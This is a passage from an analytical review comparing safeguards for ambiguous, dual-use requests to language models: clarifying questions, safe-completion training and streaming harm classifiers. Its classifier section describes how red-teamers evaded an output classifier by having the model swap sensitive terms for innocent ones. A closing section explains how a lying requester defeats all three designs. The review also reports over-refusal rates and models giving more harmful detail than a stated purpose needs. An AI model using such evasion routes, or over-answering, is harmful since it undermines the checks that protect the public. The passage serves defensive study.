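$$u = 0.5 \times \text{uncertainty} + 0.5 \times \text{risk} \geq 0.65$$

Both quantities range from 0 to 1. Uncertainty is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own words. Risk is a small network's estimate of how likely the current step is to lead to harm, based on the model's internal state. An uncertainty of 0.9 and a risk of 0.2 give a score of 0.55, so the model continues without asking. It does ask when the score is 0.7, as with an uncertainty of 0.6 and a risk of 0.8.

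When simulated users had an unsafe intent, SAFE-PRO gave an unsafe answer in 15.8% of conversations, compared with 38.5% for a version that could not ask questions. Refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous fell from 35.2% to 19.7%. SAFE-PRO asked an average of 0.62 questions in the conversations it completed safely. A version that considered only uncertainty asked roughly two questions and still gave unsafe answers in 30.8% of conversations with unsafe intent.

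The simulated users did not lie. Those with an unsafe intent confirmed it, for instance by saying that they planned to combine the products for stronger cleaning. Someone who doesn't know about chlorine gas has no reason to hide this plan, so the results are more informative about accidents than about malicious users.

SAFE-PRO's rule also has a gap when a model is certain of its reading. The model's uncertainty is then close to 0, so its score cannot go much above 0.5 even at the highest risk, and it never asks the user. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters for the commitment hypothesis because the models that most need to ask are those that have committed to a dangerous reading.

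### What models do with a stated purpose

*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who explain themselves without being asked, using 398 requests that sounded harmful but had a harmless purpose. In one, the user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and later mentions a marketing course. For each request, language models wrote a checklist of information that would serve the harmless purpose, leaving out anything that could enable misuse.

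The table shows four of the 14 models, before and after the user explained the purpose.

| Model | Checklist covered, first reply | Checklist covered, after explanation | Harmful content, first reply | Harmful content, after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 57.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
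| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

Part of the increase in harmful content comes from the model giving more replies, any of which could be harmful. On a scale from 1 to 5, Qwen3-Next-80B's average harm score rose by 2.4 points when users explained their purpose, but it also rose by 1.8 points when they only pushed back, rephrased the request or made small talk.

Since the checklists left out dangerous information, a model could have covered every item safely. Most models instead gave more than the stated purpose required. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to safe coverage, with much better coverage and only slightly more harmful content. A liar could offer the same explanations, so a stated purpose narrows the help only if the model limits its answer to what that purpose requires.

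The harm score also varied with how users explained their purpose. When they repeated the request with the purpose attached, the harm score was 0.84 points above the model's average and coverage was 14.9 percentage points above average. When they explained the purpose without repeating the request, the harm score was 0.32 points above average and coverage was slightly higher, at 16.4 percentage points above average. After asking a clarifying question, a model may therefore be safer answering the stated purpose than returning to the original request.

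### Rewarding a safe answer

OpenAI's safe-completion training for GPT-5, which Yuan and colleagues describe, tries to make the answer safe even when the purpose remains unclear. Instead of rewarding the correct choice between complying and refusing, it scores the answer's helpfulness, *h*, and its compliance with the safety policy, *s*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

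Suppose someone asks for the electrical specifications to set off a pyrotechnic charge. A full answer might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. General guidance with a safe alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal and suggesting alternatives, so the model can get a reward without fully answering the request.

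GPT-5 took this middle course with the engineering-style request that o3 had answered in full. It declined to give currents or resistances but pointed the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheets.

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, mostly about sensitive topics. GPT-5's answers to dual-use prompts were safe 9 percentage points more often than o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained a pair of models that differed only in the type of safety training. The safe-completion model was again safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones.

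Human reviewers compared two matched models, one trained to give safe completions and one trained to refuse, on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. In this controlled test, safe-completion training improved helpfulness more than safety.

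GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious than o3's. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

This training does not depend on whether a model interprets a request before it judges harm, because the reward is based only on the request and the final answer. A model that writes out the firing circuit loses the reward whether it committed to the engineering reading or noticed the danger and continued. With enough examples, it can learn to leave out such details under either reading.

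The model may still learn incompletely. Uppaal and colleagues found that high-level answers to dual-use requests are often unsafe. The reward also has no effect on individual answers after training.

### Checking the answer as the model writes it

Developers can also check each answer with a classifier, a model trained to detect harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Anthropic developed for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

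The previous version used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Attackers could get past the answer classifier by having the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that the answer looked harmless when read without the request. Anthropic therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. People hired to attack the systems found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old version and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the new one, which is about half as many per attempt.

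The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the old version. To reduce this, the final system starts with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the internal states that the model produces anyway. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier evaluates the exchange and the system combines the two scores. This takes 3.5% of the old version's computing.

In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's ordinary traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of it to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. It is unclear how much safer one of the newer systems is than the other, because both had so few weaknesses.

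A probe that runs throughout the answer is well suited to catching harm that becomes clear only late, which a check on the request alone would miss. Cunningham and colleagues designed the probe's training so that it can treat the start of an exchange as harmless even if harm follows, which means it does not have to settle on a reading at the start. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training so that one alarming word would not be enough to stop an answer.

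A classifier has much more difficulty when the harm depends on who is asking. If a photographer and a gunman ask the same question about the parade and get the same list of rooftops, the classifier receives two identical exchanges. Instructions for a chemical weapon are dangerous whoever receives them, so this method handles weapons more easily than many dual-use requests.

A stricter judge could assume that the user means harm. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues tell the judge to label an answer unsafe if it would be harmful under the harmful interpretation of the request. The judge then doesn't have to work out what the user meant, but if the rule were used as a filter, it would withhold the list of rooftops from every photographer. OpenAI's policy is to refuse when users clearly state a harmful intent, even if the information would otherwise be allowed, but this depends on users revealing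 their intent.

### How the designs compare

None of these studies tested all three designs on the same requests, so the comparison below combines separate results with the reasoning above.

| | Listing readings | Asking the user | Judging the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request from a harmful asker | Safer if the readings need different answers and the model declines the harmful one | Safer if the asker is honest or the reply leads to a narrower answer | Safer if the information is dangerous in anyone's hands |
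| Ambiguous request from a harmless asker | Immediate help, with some irrelevant readings | Help after a delay | Immediate help, sometimes with details missing |
| Computing cost | A longer reply | At least one extra reply | Extra training, a classifier or both |
| Burden on the user | Finding the relevant answer | Explaining what they meant | None, unless the system withholds something they need |

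A developer could combine the designs by having the model list the readings when there are few and their answers differ, ask the user when the probability of harm is near the threshold, and send every answer through a classifier. This would cover the examples of the dog and the neighbour, the two cleaning products and the pyrotechnic charge.

A gunman who claims to be a photographer could still get past all three methods: listing readings, asking the user and judging the answer. He would get the same list of rooftops as a photographer, he would lie if the model asked him a question, and a classifier would rate the list as harmless. The model can make the answer less useful to him, but that also makes it less useful to photographers.
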